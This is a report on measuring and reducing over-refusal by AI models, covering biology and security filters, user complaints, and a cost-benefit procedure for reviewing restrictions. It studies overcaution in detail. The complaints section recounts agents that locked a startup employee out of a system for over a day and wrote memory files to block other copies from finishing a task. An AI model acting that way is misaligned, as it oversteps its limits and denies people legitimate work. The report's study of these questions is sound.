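The company's test of Grok 4.6 had a very different outcome. According to LatchBio, it was the only model tested that, in every harness, refused more than half of the disguised hazards and completed more than half of the routine tasks. Its J must therefore have been positive in every harness, unlike that of nearly every configuration in the original study. The model itself made almost all the refusals. It helped with neutralizing toxins but not with redesigning them, and it recognized a virus in a deliberately mislabeled file. Earlier versions of Grok 4.6 had done worse.

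A model that scores just above 50% could still miss almost half of the hidden hazards. Even so, Grok 4.6 is evidence that a capable model can use its knowledge of biology to refuse more selectively, and that over-refusal in this field can fall from one version to the next.

### Security work

Security has fewer independent tests of this kind. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* points out that existing benchmarks mainly measure how well AI agents carry out attacks and neglect the question of when they should refuse. Most of the evidence about harmless security work therefore comes from Anthropic.

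In the summary of its Sonnet 5 system card, Anthropic reported mixed results on cybersecurity requests in Claude Code. Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more harmless ones.

Because Opus 5 was better at hacking than Opus 4.8, Anthropic gave it safeguards resembling those of Fable 5. These safeguards covered far more harmful activity than those on earlier Opus models. Anthropic's definition of harmful activity here includes high-risk dual-use work, some of which security professionals do legitimately, so a penetration tester without special access would probably be blocked more often on Opus 5 than on Opus 4.8.

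Ordinary programmers fared better. In the July run of Anthropic's test on purely defensive sessions, Opus 5's filter blocked significantly fewer sessions than Fable 5's, while catching nearly as much harmful activity. Anthropic expected programmers to have a similar experience to the one they had with earlier Opus models. The test was more realistic than most because it used real requests, but Anthropic chose the sessions and set the policy behind the test.

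Benchmark scores give another estimate of how much the filters reduce performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming by AI agents, Anthropic reports 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. The stricter safeguards seem to have kept Fable 5.1 from completing about one in twelve of the tasks it could otherwise have completed, even though an Opus model took over when a filter intervened. The filters may have been meant to stop some of those tasks, and the five-point gap could partly be chance.

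The older filters may have lowered performance more. Fable 5 scored 42.0% on the same test, ten points below Opus 5, although Anthropic considered Fable 5 the more capable model overall. When Fable 5's cybersecurity filter was triggered, Opus 4.8, a weaker model than either, finished the task, which could account for part of the gap.

### Why the published rates differ so much

Anthropic reported that Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless prompts and that fallbacks occurred in up to 5% of sessions at launch. Both figures can be correct, because the first measures refusals per harmless prompt and the second measures the share of sessions with a fallback.

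| Measure | What it counts | Filters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's over-refusal test | Harmless single messages on sensitive subjects | Off | Fable 5 refused 0.01% |
| Launch traffic | Sessions on any subject | On | Fable 5 fell back in under 5% |
| Vals AI's run of GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | On | Fable 5 refused at least 38% |
| LatchBio's run of TxBench-PP | Specialist biology tasks | On | Fable 5.1 answered 7% |

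The filters are the most important difference, because they blocked many biology requests before they reached the model. The gap appears with Opus 4.8 as well as Fable 5. Without filters, Opus 4.8 refused 0.35% of Anthropic's harmless prompts, but through the company's service it refused 57% of RefusalBench's benign requests. Part of that gap comes from the choice of requests, since RefusalBench covers only protein design.

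A session can also contain many requests, and one fallback is enough to count it. Suppose a filter stops one exchange in 2,000, and a programming session has 100 exchanges. If the blocks are independent, the share of sessions with at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^100 ≈ 0.049

A filter that stops 0.05% of exchanges would therefore interrupt about 4.9% of sessions. Real blocks cluster around certain subjects, so the same number of blocks would affect fewer sessions but disrupt each more.

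Not every fallback is an error. In its launch announcement, Anthropic listed cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities among the reasons for a fallback. The 5% of sessions with a fallback include harmful requests, dual-use requests that the policy deliberately blocks, and harmless requests caught by mistake. The launch figure doesn't separate these groups, so 5% is only an upper limit on the rate of mistaken fallbacks.

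Scores that include the fallback answers can hide the filters altogether. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, ranked Fable 5 first on its index with fallback to Opus 4.8 switched on, four points ahead of Opus 4.8. This score is fair for a customer who uses the same setting, but a biologist choosing a model would learn little from it, because Opus 4.8 would answer most biology questions.

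### Whether stronger models need wider filters

A developer could accept all these figures and still defend the filters. Anthropic argues that Fable 5 could give a malicious user help that isn't available elsewhere, and that dangerous biology often looks like ordinary research. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. If a stronger model makes misuse ten times as harmful and nothing else changes, the developer should block requests that are only a tenth as likely to be malicious. The filter then blocks more harmless requests, even if it is as accurate as before.

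This reasoning explains some of the pattern. Fable 5.1 blocks more defensive security work than the weaker Opus 5, and Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking. A higher refusal rate in these fields therefore does not prove that a developer has forgotten to remove old restrictions.

Mistakenly blocking a request does more harm when the model is more capable. Anthropic's protein designers worked about ten times faster on parts of drug design with Mythos 5, so a scientist who can't use it loses more than one whom a weaker model refuses. If the harm from misuse and the harm from mistaken refusals both grew tenfold, the right threshold for blocking requests would stay the same. If another model answers instead, the scientist loses only the difference between the two models, which is small for a simple question but may be large for a difficult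 analysis.

The argument also depends on a wider filter stopping more dangerous work, which the hidden-hazard tasks give reason to doubt. Blocking more requests that mention pathogens does not catch a toxin concealed in a data file. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* argues for precision instead, because only a tiny fraction of biological knowledge is dangerous enough to restrict. SecureBio aims to prevent biological catastrophes, so its support for narrower limits is more persuasive than similar advice from a company that needs permissive models.

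A wide public filter would do less damage if professionals could get past it. But in September 2026, Anthropic's verification programs gave only a set of American organizations access to Mythos 5.1, the less restricted model. A university laboratory in Brazil or Kenya doing the same harmless research would have had to use Opus 5.

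## User complaints as evidence

In June 2026 a scientist complained that Claude Fable 5's filter had reacted to a session in which he had typed only "hello". Benchmark writers can only include requests they think of, and few would think of that one. Tests built from isolated questions would probably have missed the fault.

Complaints can also describe how a refusal affected someone's work. *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026) lists refusals that themselves caused damage. In one case, an AI agent locked someone at a startup out of the company's AI system for more than 24 hours. In another, agents wrote memory files to stop other copies from completing a task. A refusal rate would count each case as a single refusal or miss it entirely.

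Complaints are much weaker evidence of how often refusals happen or what causes them. Three episodes from the summer of 2026 show the value and limits of complaints.

### "Hello" and the Fable 5 launch

The day after Fable 5's release, Claburn (2026) collected early complaints in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, an article for the technology news site The Register. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, had filed a bug report on GitHub, where Anthropic takes reports about Claude Code. Almost every session on his account switched to Opus 4.8 at the first message, even when he had typed only "hello!" and opened no files. Other GitHub reports described trouble editing a security architect's résumé and trouble with software for managing non-research laboratories. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz wrote on X that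 the filter flagged the word "cancer".

Despite the headline, Famulare probably got an answer, since Opus 4.8 can handle a greeting, but not from the model he had chosen. He called the switch silent, but Claburn wrote that users received a notice when this happened.

Other people's tests support the complaints about biology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* gives the question "What is protein?" as an example of the filters' strictness. The pseudonymous tester seconds0 put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5 in Claude Code for *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. The filter blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology. It blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, and Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

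The biology complaints were therefore well founded, but someone who read only the complaints might have thought that Fable 5 blocked all kinds of harmless requests. The test gives less support to the security complaints, because the filter blocked none of the 15 computer-security questions. However, those questions asked for knowledge rather than practical work.

### A refusal that disappeared on the second try

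A month later, Grush (2026) described a different kind of refusal in *I used to love Claude*, written for the technology site Android Authority. He asked Claude Sonnet 5 to help with a story in which aliens bring lost texts that cast doubt on religious claims. Claude refused, and kept refusing after he explained that the story was fiction. When he repeated the prompts in a new conversation, Claude went along with the scenario.

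This complaint is unusually useful because most don't include a retest. But one refusal in two attempts is compatible with a true refusal rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

Grush first noticed more pushback after Fable 5 went offline in June, and he suspected that Anthropic had tightened its guardrails on several models to satisfy the government. The timing fits, but the safeguard Anthropic added in June filtered for hacking and wouldn't have blocked a story about religion. Claude also argued with Grush about the story, so the refusal almost certainly came from the model itself.

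His impression of Sonnet 5 has better support than his explanation. In Anthropic's own test with the app's system prompt, Sonnet 5 refused harmless prompts nearly three times as often as Opus 4.8.

In a poll attached to the article, 36% of 168 voters agreed that Claude had become too preachy and pushed back too hard. Another 14% reported running into a problem only once or twice, and 39% reported none. These voters had chosen to open an article about Claude getting worse, so the poll can't show how common the problem is among all users.

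### The fall in Gemini's rating

The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) reports that an update to Google's Gemini app around August 26 made its filters much stricter. Users complained that the app blocked harmless fiction and even a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. According to the article, which credits the app-tracking company MWM, the app's Play Store rating then fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars. Those figures have not been traced beyond MWM and are very unlikely to be the app's overall rating.

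In late May, Gemini had 4.6 stars from 35.8 million Play Store ratings, according to ClickYourApp's *Google Gemini*. If the store used a plain average, the number of one-star ratings needed to pull that down to 3.86 would be:

35.8 million × (4.6 − 3.86) ÷ (3.86 − 1) ≈ 9.3 million

All of these ratings would have had to arrive in the 13 days between the update and the article. Google gives recent ratings more weight, so fewer might be enough. But Tech Dev Notes, which tracks the store, recorded a drop of only 0.01 stars in Gemini's rating in a week when it gained about 638,000 reviews.

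The August figures are probably averages of the new reviews for one version, which is how MWM describes many such figures in *Market intelligence*, an index of its reports. MWM's *Google Gemini v1.2026.2171801 Fuels User Backlash with Increased AI Hallucinations* (2026) describes a fall from 3.66 to 2.87 stars on Apple's App Store after an update on June 3. Gemini's overall rating there had been 4.7 a few days earlier, and AppFollow's *Google Gemini*, which lists an update from late September, still shows 4.7. The August version number has the same format as the App Store one in June, so the August figures may not come from the Play Store.

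A real fall in new reviews wouldn't show that the filters caused it either. The June fall was almost the same size, and MWM blamed it mainly on invented facts and missing image-editing tools. Three weeks before the August update, *Is Google deliberately 'dumbing down' Gemini?* (Shapiro, 2026) reported complaints about endless loops, lost context, replies in the wrong language and tighter usage limits.

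Ratings can fall even when an app hasn't changed. AppFollow's *Google confirms Play Store bug causing review drops, fix coming May 5th* explains that a Play Store fault in spring 2026 stopped apps' review requests from appearing. Many apps received fewer ratings as a result, and the missing ones were mostly positive, according to AppFollow's *Google Play Ratings and Review drop down* (2026). Satisfied users may rarely leave a review unless an app asks them to.

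The AI Downside also mixes complaints about the Gemini app with complaints about AI Studio, Google's separate tool for developers. It gives two dates for one forum report, August 9 and September 9, and the second is the day after the article appeared. The specific examples are more useful than the rating because someone could test them, for example by sending the Markdown question to Gemini.

### How people react to refusals

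Votes, experiments and chat logs give a more systematic picture. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) cites an analysis by Pasch of about 50,000 of these votes, in which a model's win rate fell from 36% to 8% when it refused on ethical grounds. The analysis made no causal adjustment, so part of the gap could come from differences between the prompts that models refuse and those they answer. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. Users cast fewer than three votes each on average, so the results are a poor guide to how people feel after months of using one product.

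The wording of a refusal makes a large difference to how users react. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people rate 3,840 chatbot responses. Each participant read a request with an imagined reason for making it, either harmless or harmful. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for material to offend people. Participants reacted less than half as negatively to general information without usable details as they did to a flat refusal. Their reactions to responses that explained the refusal or suggested another topic fell in between.

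A developer could therefore reduce complaints by changing how a model words its responses without changing how much it withholds. Fewer complaints after an update wouldn't prove that the model was withholding less.

Explaining refusals may also stop helping when refusals are common. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 responses each, mixing correct answers, false ones and, for most groups, refusals. People were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Explaining the refusals raised satisfaction when they were infrequent but not when they were frequent. The system in this experiment refused because it lacked information, and people may react differently when a system treats their request as dangerous.

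Kireyev measured behavior instead of opinions, using public logs of real conversations. The same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, partly by chance. For prompts with some sign of risk, Kireyev compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. The data yielded 13 precise estimates, each for one model in one set of logs. In seven of them, a refusal made users less likely to continue, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect, though in one of them users seemed more likely to continue after a refusal, which Kireyev attributes to persistent people retrying the request.

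None of this research surveys people about how often they meet refusals. The closest large survey is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, based on interviews with 80,508 Claude users in December 2025. About 11.7% said they worried that AI is too restricted, and 10.8% that it is too permissive or agreeable. The interviewer asked how AI could develop in ways that went against people's values, so some of the 11.7% may never have met an unjustified refusal. The survey also reached only active users, so it missed people who had already left.

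### Why a count of complaints misleads

The number of public complaints about over-refusal depends on three quantities:

complaints = n × r × q

The number of complaints about over-refusal depends on how many harmless requests people send, what share of them the system refuses, and what share of those refusals someone complains about. Suppose a new version halves the share of harmless requests it refuses, but people send twice as many, so the number of refusals stays the same. If news coverage also raises the share of refusals that draw a complaint from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, complaints rise tenfold even though the over-refusal rate has halved.

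The Fable 5 launch was the kind of event that raises q, because protests over the hidden limit on AI development already had many people looking for faults in the model's safeguards. Fortune (2026) traced those protests to one paragraph in a 319-page system card. A count of angry posts that week would have mixed objections to secrecy with reports of blocked biology questions.

Heavy users are more likely to have something to report. If a filter wrongly blocks one request in 2,000, someone who sends ten a week will be wrongly blocked about once in four years, while a programmer whose tools send 2,000 a week will be blocked about once a week. Both can describe their experience accurately, but the programmer is far more likely to post about it. Kireyev's results suggest that people who give up after one refusal may never complain.

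Users who want something harmful also complain about refusals. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants who imagined a harmful motive reacted more negatively to refusals than those who imagined a harmless one. Because they were playing a role, people with real harmful motives might react differently. Still, developers shouldn't treat anger in a complaint as a sign that the request was harmless.

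People also tend to blame several changes at once. Grush was already thinking of leaving Claude for Gemini because Gemini was better value. In the forum thread *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, one user listed worse usage limits and bad system instructions alongside the external filter. Loosening only the filter might still leave such users unhappy.

### From a complaint to a measurement

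A complaint is much stronger evidence once someone has reproduced the problem and estimated how often it happens. Famulare's report is a good example to work through because it is more detailed than most.

The first step is to recover everything the filter read, which was much more than "hello". *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), a blog post from Hyrax, a company that sells code review, relays Famulare's own diagnosis. Claude Code sends its system prompt, tool descriptions and the names of any connected data servers with every request. One of Famulare's servers had a name beginning "IHME_Global_Burden_of_Disease", which a biology filter might associate with dangerous research. The filter reacted in six consecutive sessions.

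The next step is to find out which part of the system was responsible. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how a program can check whether a fallback model produced the response. Famulare reported a refusal-fallback event, which points to the filter. Without that record, an ordinary software fault could look the same. In *Fable 5 selection switches to Composer and re-enables Composer model*, users of the programming tool Cursor describe being silently switched from Fable 5 to another model, and a reply treats this as a fault in Cursor.

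Famulare's diagnosis is plausible, but the filter could also have been reacting to something about his account. Replaying "hello!" with one change at a time would separate the two explanations:

| Replay of "hello!" | If the server names are the cause | If the account is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| His account, his servers | Switches | Switches |
| His account, no servers | Doesn't switch | Switches |
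| His account, servers with neutral names | Doesn't switch | Switches |
| Another account, his servers | Switches | Doesn't switch |

In seconds0's exam test, all 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics got through the filter in Claude Code, so Claude Code's standard instructions and tools don't normally trigger it by themselves.

Testers should then send the same inputs to Opus 4.8 for comparison with an older model, and to Fable 5.1 and 5.2 to check whether Anthropic had fixed the fault. But seconds0 warns that Anthropic can change the filter without changing the model, so sending "hello!" to Fable 5 today might test a different filter from the one Famulare encountered. Only Anthropic could rerun the original filter, if it kept a copy.

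Checking a complaint about a refusal that the model wrote itself requires many retries. If Sonnet 5 refused Grush's story 10% of the time, a single retry would get the story 90% of the time and make the complaint look false. Twenty retries would produce at least one refusal about 88% of the time.

Reviewers should then judge whether the request was harmless, without knowing that it came from a complaint or that a filter blocked it. To keep them from guessing, the researcher should mix it with harmful requests and with ordinary ones that weren't blocked. Reviewers would surely judge a greeting sent with the name of a disease database to be harmless. They might disagree about some requests involving laboratory work, and the researcher should report how often they did.

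The last step, estimating frequency, requires a random sample of real traffic, which usually only the developer has. Suppose that its logs show a filter interrupting 4% of sessions, and that reviewers examine 300 of those interruptions at random and judge 180 to be mistakes. The share of all sessions with a mistaken interruption would be:

0.04 × (180 ÷ 300) = 2.4%

The margin of error would be about 0.2 percentage points. At the launch, Claburn asked Anthropic to quantify its refusals and got no immediate reply. A review of this kind would have supplied the number. To measure the fault Famulare encountered, Anthropic could limit the sample to sessions that switched models at the first message. It could also add his full input, including the server names, to the tests it runs before each release, to catch the same fault in a later filter before users did.

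## Deciding whether a restriction still earns its cost

After measuring how often a restriction blocks harmless requests, a developer also needs to estimate how much harm removing it would cause. This is harder because an effective restriction leaves few incidents to count. The procedure proposed below combines ideas from AI companies, hospitals and legislatures.

### Recording the reason

When developers add a restriction, they should write down what prompted the restriction, who is responsible for it and when someone will review it. They should also record examples of the requests it is meant to stop, and the evidence that would justify removing it. People can agree on that evidence most easily at the start, before anyone has a stake in whether the restriction stays.

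The review date should depend on how quickly the reason for a rule could change. If a rule corrects a fault in one model, the developer should review it when the next model comes out. If a rule exists because no other AI system offers the same dangerous help, the developer should review it whenever a rival releases a comparable model. A yearly review would have been enough to catch the copyright cutoff in Claude's system prompt, which has been out of date since 2025.

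### Finding what the restriction alone blocks

The developer next makes a copy of the system without the restriction and replays stored requests through both versions. If the full system blocks a request and the copy answers it, only the restriction was blocking it. Reviewers then sort a random sample of these requests into harmless and harmful. Requests that another layer still stops don't count for or against the restriction, because removing it wouldn't change what happens to them.

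A replay is simple for a filter or a line in a system prompt. Anthropic has run a similar comparison with and without Claude's whole system prompt. To test a trained habit, the developer would have to train a second model without the relevant examples, so it would probably wait until the next round of training.

Stored requests don't represent every user. Anthropic lets eligible business customers use Fable 5.1 without the company retaining their data, and it is building a system that keeps such data in storage the customer controls. A replay by Anthropic would miss these customers' requests unless they agreed to run it themselves. It would also miss requests that people stopped making after several refusals, so an old restriction may do more harm than the replay shows.

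### Comparing benefit and cost

The monthly benefit and cost of a restriction are:

Benefit = harmful attempts × share that only this rule stops × share where the answer would have added real help × loss per case

Cost = harmless requests that only this rule blocks × cost of each + upkeep

Upkeep covers the computing power and staff time that the rule needs. In the invented example below, it is zero.

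Suppose people send 100 million harmless requests a month and the rule alone blocks 0.02% of them, or 20,000. If each block costs the user $2, which is about five minutes at $24 an hour, the total cost is $40,000 a month. People also make 500 harmful attempts a month. The rule alone stops 30% of these, or 150, and in 2% of those 150 the answer would have given the person real help. The rule therefore prevents three cases a month, and it is worth keeping if the average loss per case is more than:

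$40,000 ÷ 3 ≈ $13,300

The developer should remove the rule if a typical case is a $500 fraud, but the rule is well worth its cost if a typical case is a ransomware attack that shuts down a hospital. The developer only needs to judge whether the loss is more or less than $13,300, not estimate it precisely.

The break-even figure is sensitive to the inputs:

| Change to the example | Monthly cost | Cases prevented | Break-even loss per case |
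|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40,000 | 3 | $13,300 |
| A fallback model answers, so each block costs $0.20 | $4,000 | 3 | $1,300 |
| Upkeep costs $20,000 | $60,000 | 3 | $20,000 |
| A new filter stops most of the same attempts, so the rule alone stops only 3% | $40,000 | 0.3 | $133,000 |

The last row assumes that the new filter doesn't block the same harmless requests. It shows how a restriction can lose most of its value when a developer improves another part of the system.

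The share of answers that would have added real help is usually the least certain input. If it could be anywhere from 0.2% to 10%, the break-even loss could range from $133,000 down to $2,700. A developer confident that each case costs millions can keep the rule without more research, but one who thinks the likely loss is $20,000 needs a better estimate of the share before deciding.

A rule that passes this test may still be too broad. Suppose each case costs $50,000, so the rule's benefit is $150,000 a month and its net value, after the $40,000 cost of refusing harmless requests, is $110,000. Suppose also that 16,000 of the 20,000 harmless requests are students' questions, and that refusing questions of this kind accounts for only 0.3 of the three prevented cases. If the developer exempts those questions, the benefit falls to $135,000, but the cost falls to $8,000, so the net value rises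 to $127,000. The developer should therefore compare the benefit and cost of each part of a rule separately, wherever the system can tell the parts apart.

### Whether the answer would have helped

An answer adds real help only if the person couldn't easily have got it elsewhere. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model past its safeguards, rates them partly by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models. A jailbreak that takes the attacker no further gets the lowest rating, whatever the model produced. Developers could use the same comparison to review restrictions.

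Anthropic illustrates this with a hypothetical example involving Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been rated severe. If a present-day model did the same, the rating would be zero, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell.

A restriction can lose its benefit once attackers can get equally useful help elsewhere, even if the model and the rule stay the same. To check for this, a developer could give the same harmful requests to its own model, with the restriction off, and to the best alternatives available to attackers. Experts who don't know where each answer came from would then judge whether the developer's model would help an attacker more than the alternatives would.

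Anthropic's comparison would need adjusting for some harms. It gives the most weight to help that speeds up experts, which suits advanced hacking. But a restriction on writing scam messages might mainly stop unskilled people, and could prevent many small losses even though the blocked answers wouldn't help an expert.

If every developer lifts restrictions because the same help is available elsewhere, the least careful company ends up setting the standard for all of them. Once one company lifts a restriction, each rival can argue that its own no longer prevents anything. Each could be right, but together they remove a protection that they could all have kept. An open model that people have already downloaded is a much stronger reason to lift a restriction than a rival's online service. Nobody can recall the downloaded model, so the help it gives will remain available, whereas the rival could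 tighten its service's filter next week.

### Testing removal on live traffic

If the replay and the comparison support removal, the developer can first remove the restriction for a small share of real traffic, such as 1%. This trial can show how users behave without the restriction, which stored requests can't. For example, they may ask follow-up questions that the old system never received.

The developer should choose the 1% by account, because choosing individual requests at random would give attackers an easy way around the rule. Someone who sent the same harmful request 100 times would have a 63% chance of reaching the unrestricted version at least once:

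1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

Attackers can also open many accounts, so a trial should leave out new ones. Anthropic reports that groups trying to copy its models' abilities often use thousands of fake accounts.

In the invented example, a 1% trial would unblock about 200 harmless requests a month, enough to find out whether users benefit. But the expected number of harmful cases is only 0.03 a month, so the developer would wait almost three years on average to see one. A trial is therefore a good way to measure how much a restriction hinders harmless users, but the developer has to rely mainly on tests with simulated attackers to estimate how much harm it prevents.

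After the trial, the developer keeps, narrows or retires the restriction. Before narrowing or retiring it, the developer should decide what would justify reversing the change, such as a confirmed case of misuse or a sharp rise in suspicious conversations. The developer should also keep the old version ready.

People keep the answers they received while a filter was off, even if the developer later restores it. This matters little for spam, since the developer can stop the next batch. For a weapon design, one answer could be enough to cause serious harm, so the developer needs much stronger evidence before it starts even a small trial without the filter.

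### Rare disasters

Some restrictions exist to prevent an event that has never happened. Suppose the rule in the example guards against a disaster that would cost $10 billion. It still costs users $40,000 a month, so it is worth keeping if it lowers the monthly probability of the disaster by more than:

$40,000 ÷ $10,000,000,000 = 0.000004

That is 4 in a million, or about one disaster every 21,000 years. A rule could therefore be worth keeping even if nobody who worked on it ever saw it prevent anything.

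Years without a disaster are very little evidence that such a rule is unnecessary. Suppose a developer turns the rule off and observes 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The developer therefore can't rule out lower rates with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. To show that the monthly probability of disaster was below 4 in a million, the developer would need about 750,000 months, or 62,500 years, without a disaster.

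More testing can help with part of the problem. A developer can run millions of simulated attacks and establish that very few get past the remaining safeguards. However, the result applies only to attacks like those tested, and it doesn't show how often real groups would attempt an attack.

A developer doesn't have to keep every rule that someone can connect to a disaster, since almost any rule can be connected to one. It is better to break the probability of disaster into steps that experts can debate. For example, they might estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance each month that a capable group seeks this kind of help, a 10% chance that only this rule would stop it, and a 1% chance that the answer would decide whether its plan succeeded. Multiplying these gives 1 in a million a month, so the rule wouldn't be worth keeping. But if each estimate were half the true figure, the probability would be 8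 in a million and the developer should keep the rule.

Experts will often disagree by at least that much. Making the rule more precise can resolve the dispute even if they still disagree about the probability. If the rule blocked 90% fewer harmless requests with the same protection, the monthly cost would fall to $4,000 and the break-even probability to 0.4 in a million. The rule would then be worth keeping under either estimate.

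### Deterrence, overlap and the law

The count of harmful attempts may be too low because a restriction discourages people from trying. Most attackers won't bother asking a model for malware if they know it refuses to write it. If removing the rule raised the 500 monthly attempts in the example to 2,500, the rule would be preventing 15 cases a month instead of three, and the break-even loss would fall to about $2,700. An unannounced trial would miss this effect, since attackers wouldn't know anything had changed. The developer therefore has to keep watching for several months after announcing the removal.

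A restriction that deters attackers doesn't prevent harm, though, if they get the same help from another model.

A safeguard can be useful even when it overlaps with another. Anthropic describes its safeguards as "defense in depth", meaning that none is perfect alone but together they are hard to beat. Suppose two filters each miss 5% of harmful attempts, and their misses are independent. Together they miss 0.25%, so about one of 500 harmful attempts would get through. If either filter were removed, 25 would.

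Two filters that catch exactly the same attempts each have no marginal benefit, but one may still be worth keeping as a backup in case attackers find a way past the other. If the backup also blocks exactly the same harmless requests as the main filter, keeping it adds maintenance work but no extra refusals for users. The developer should then assess the pair as a single restriction and test the backup with the main filter switched off. After removing any rule, the developer should repeat the calculation for the rules that overlapped with it, since their marginal benefit will have risen.

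Sometimes the law requires a restriction, and the developer can't choose whether to keep it. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, recounts that the US Commerce Department issued its June export order after Anthropic didn't immediately fix the reported bypass and disable access to Fable 5. Inconvenience to programmers isn't grounds for refusing such an order. But a company can separate what the law requires from any restrictions it has added beyond that, and apply the comparison to the additions.

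A developer should also assess its own legal and commercial risks separately from harm to the public. A rule against drawing cartoon characters may save the company from a lawsuit while preventing almost no harm to anyone else. The company may reasonably keep the rule but shouldn't call it a safety measure. Victims of fraud, however, are often not the developer's customers, so a company that counted only its own losses would remove some restrictions that protect other people.

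### Values that are hard to price

A dollar figure for each refusal can hide important differences. Five lost minutes may be a fair estimate for a programmer who rephrases a request, but it is a poor one for someone who asks about domestic violence, gets a refusal and doesn't ask again. The benefits of a restriction can be equally hard to price. Google Photos spared people an insult when it stopped using the label "gorilla", but that benefit has no market price.

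One reply is that a developer makes these tradeoffs whether or not it writes them down, and a break-even figure at least makes them visible. Someone who finds it offensive to assign a value to an insult can still decide whether preventing three insults a month justifies blocking 20,000 harmless requests. This reply is good as long as the people deciding see the actual requests as well as the total.

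The total also leaves out how the blocked requests are distributed among users. The 20,000 blocked requests might come from 20,000 people who each lose a few minutes, or from 100 researchers who are each blocked 200 times a month and can't do their jobs. The formula gives the same result in both cases. A developer could add a limit, such as a maximum refusal rate for any one profession's ordinary work, and require a specific justification for exceeding it. Such a limit would have drawn attention to biologists when Fable 5 launched, although Anthropic could still have decided that the danger justified the filter.

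### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

Legislatures sometimes give a law an expiry date, known as a sunset clause, so that it lapses unless they vote to renew it. The US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress briefly extended the deadline and then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The expiry dates forced Congress to choose in both cases, but they couldn't ensure that it had good evidence about whether the laws worked.

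The main advantage of expiry dates for an AI developer is that an employee who wants to keep a restriction has to make the case for it. Otherwise, an employee who wants to remove it has to propose the change and risk the blame. However, a vital safeguard could lapse because the person responsible for it was away. Automatic expiry therefore suits restrictions on minor harms, such as clumsy jokes or outdated copyright dates. For restrictions against severe harm, the developer should schedule a review but keep the restriction in force until someone decides to change it.

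Scheduled reviews can become a formality. Since 1980, US law has required federal agencies to review rules that significantly affect many small businesses within ten years of issuing them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported in 2007 that these mandatory reviews mostly led to no change, while voluntary reviews led to action more often. Mandatory reviews may still be useful, since agencies probably volunteered to review rules they already suspected had problems. But the finding suggests that an AI developer should combine fixed review dates with other triggers, such as a cluster of complaints that the developer has reproduced or a rule that suddenly blocks more than usual.

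### How a hospital cut its computer alerts

Hospitals have a similar problem with the automatic warnings in their medical record systems. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites earlier research that found staff ignored as many as 96% of alerts. When most warnings are irrelevant, doctors can miss the ones that matter.

In 2020, Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee had 419 kinds of clinical alerts, which appeared 488,425 times a week. Staff accepted them 1.5% of the time. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo et al., 2022) describes how the hospital recruited 24 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other staff to review alerts in a program called Clickbusters, which awarded points for improvements and a prize to the winners.

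The reviewers followed ten steps. They first examined an alert's logic, how often staff accepted the alert and the records of why the hospital had created it. They then looked at individual cases from the user's point of view, checked the medical evidence and discussed possible changes with the people affected. Finally, they made the change in a test system, released it and monitored the results. The program's organizers advised making only one or a few changes at a time so that the hospital could undo them. They also reminded participants that leaving things as they are isn't necessarily safe.

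In two rounds of about three months each, participants reviewed 84 alerts. They turned off 10, changed 42 and left 32 alone. As a result, alerts appeared 71,227 fewer times a week, a drop of about 15%. The researchers adjusted this figure for changes in unmodified alerts over the same period, because the pandemic and the time of year also affected how often alerts appeared.

A single unnecessary alert about managing chronic illness accounted for 40,813 of the 71,227, or 57%. If AI restrictions are similarly uneven, a developer could get most of the possible improvement by fixing the few that block harmless requests most often. Vanderbilt ranked its alerts by the number of times each appeared, plus ten times the number of times it interrupted staff and they overrode it. A developer could adapt this by counting each fallback once and each outright refusal ten times, although the right weight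 would depend on how good the fallback model is.

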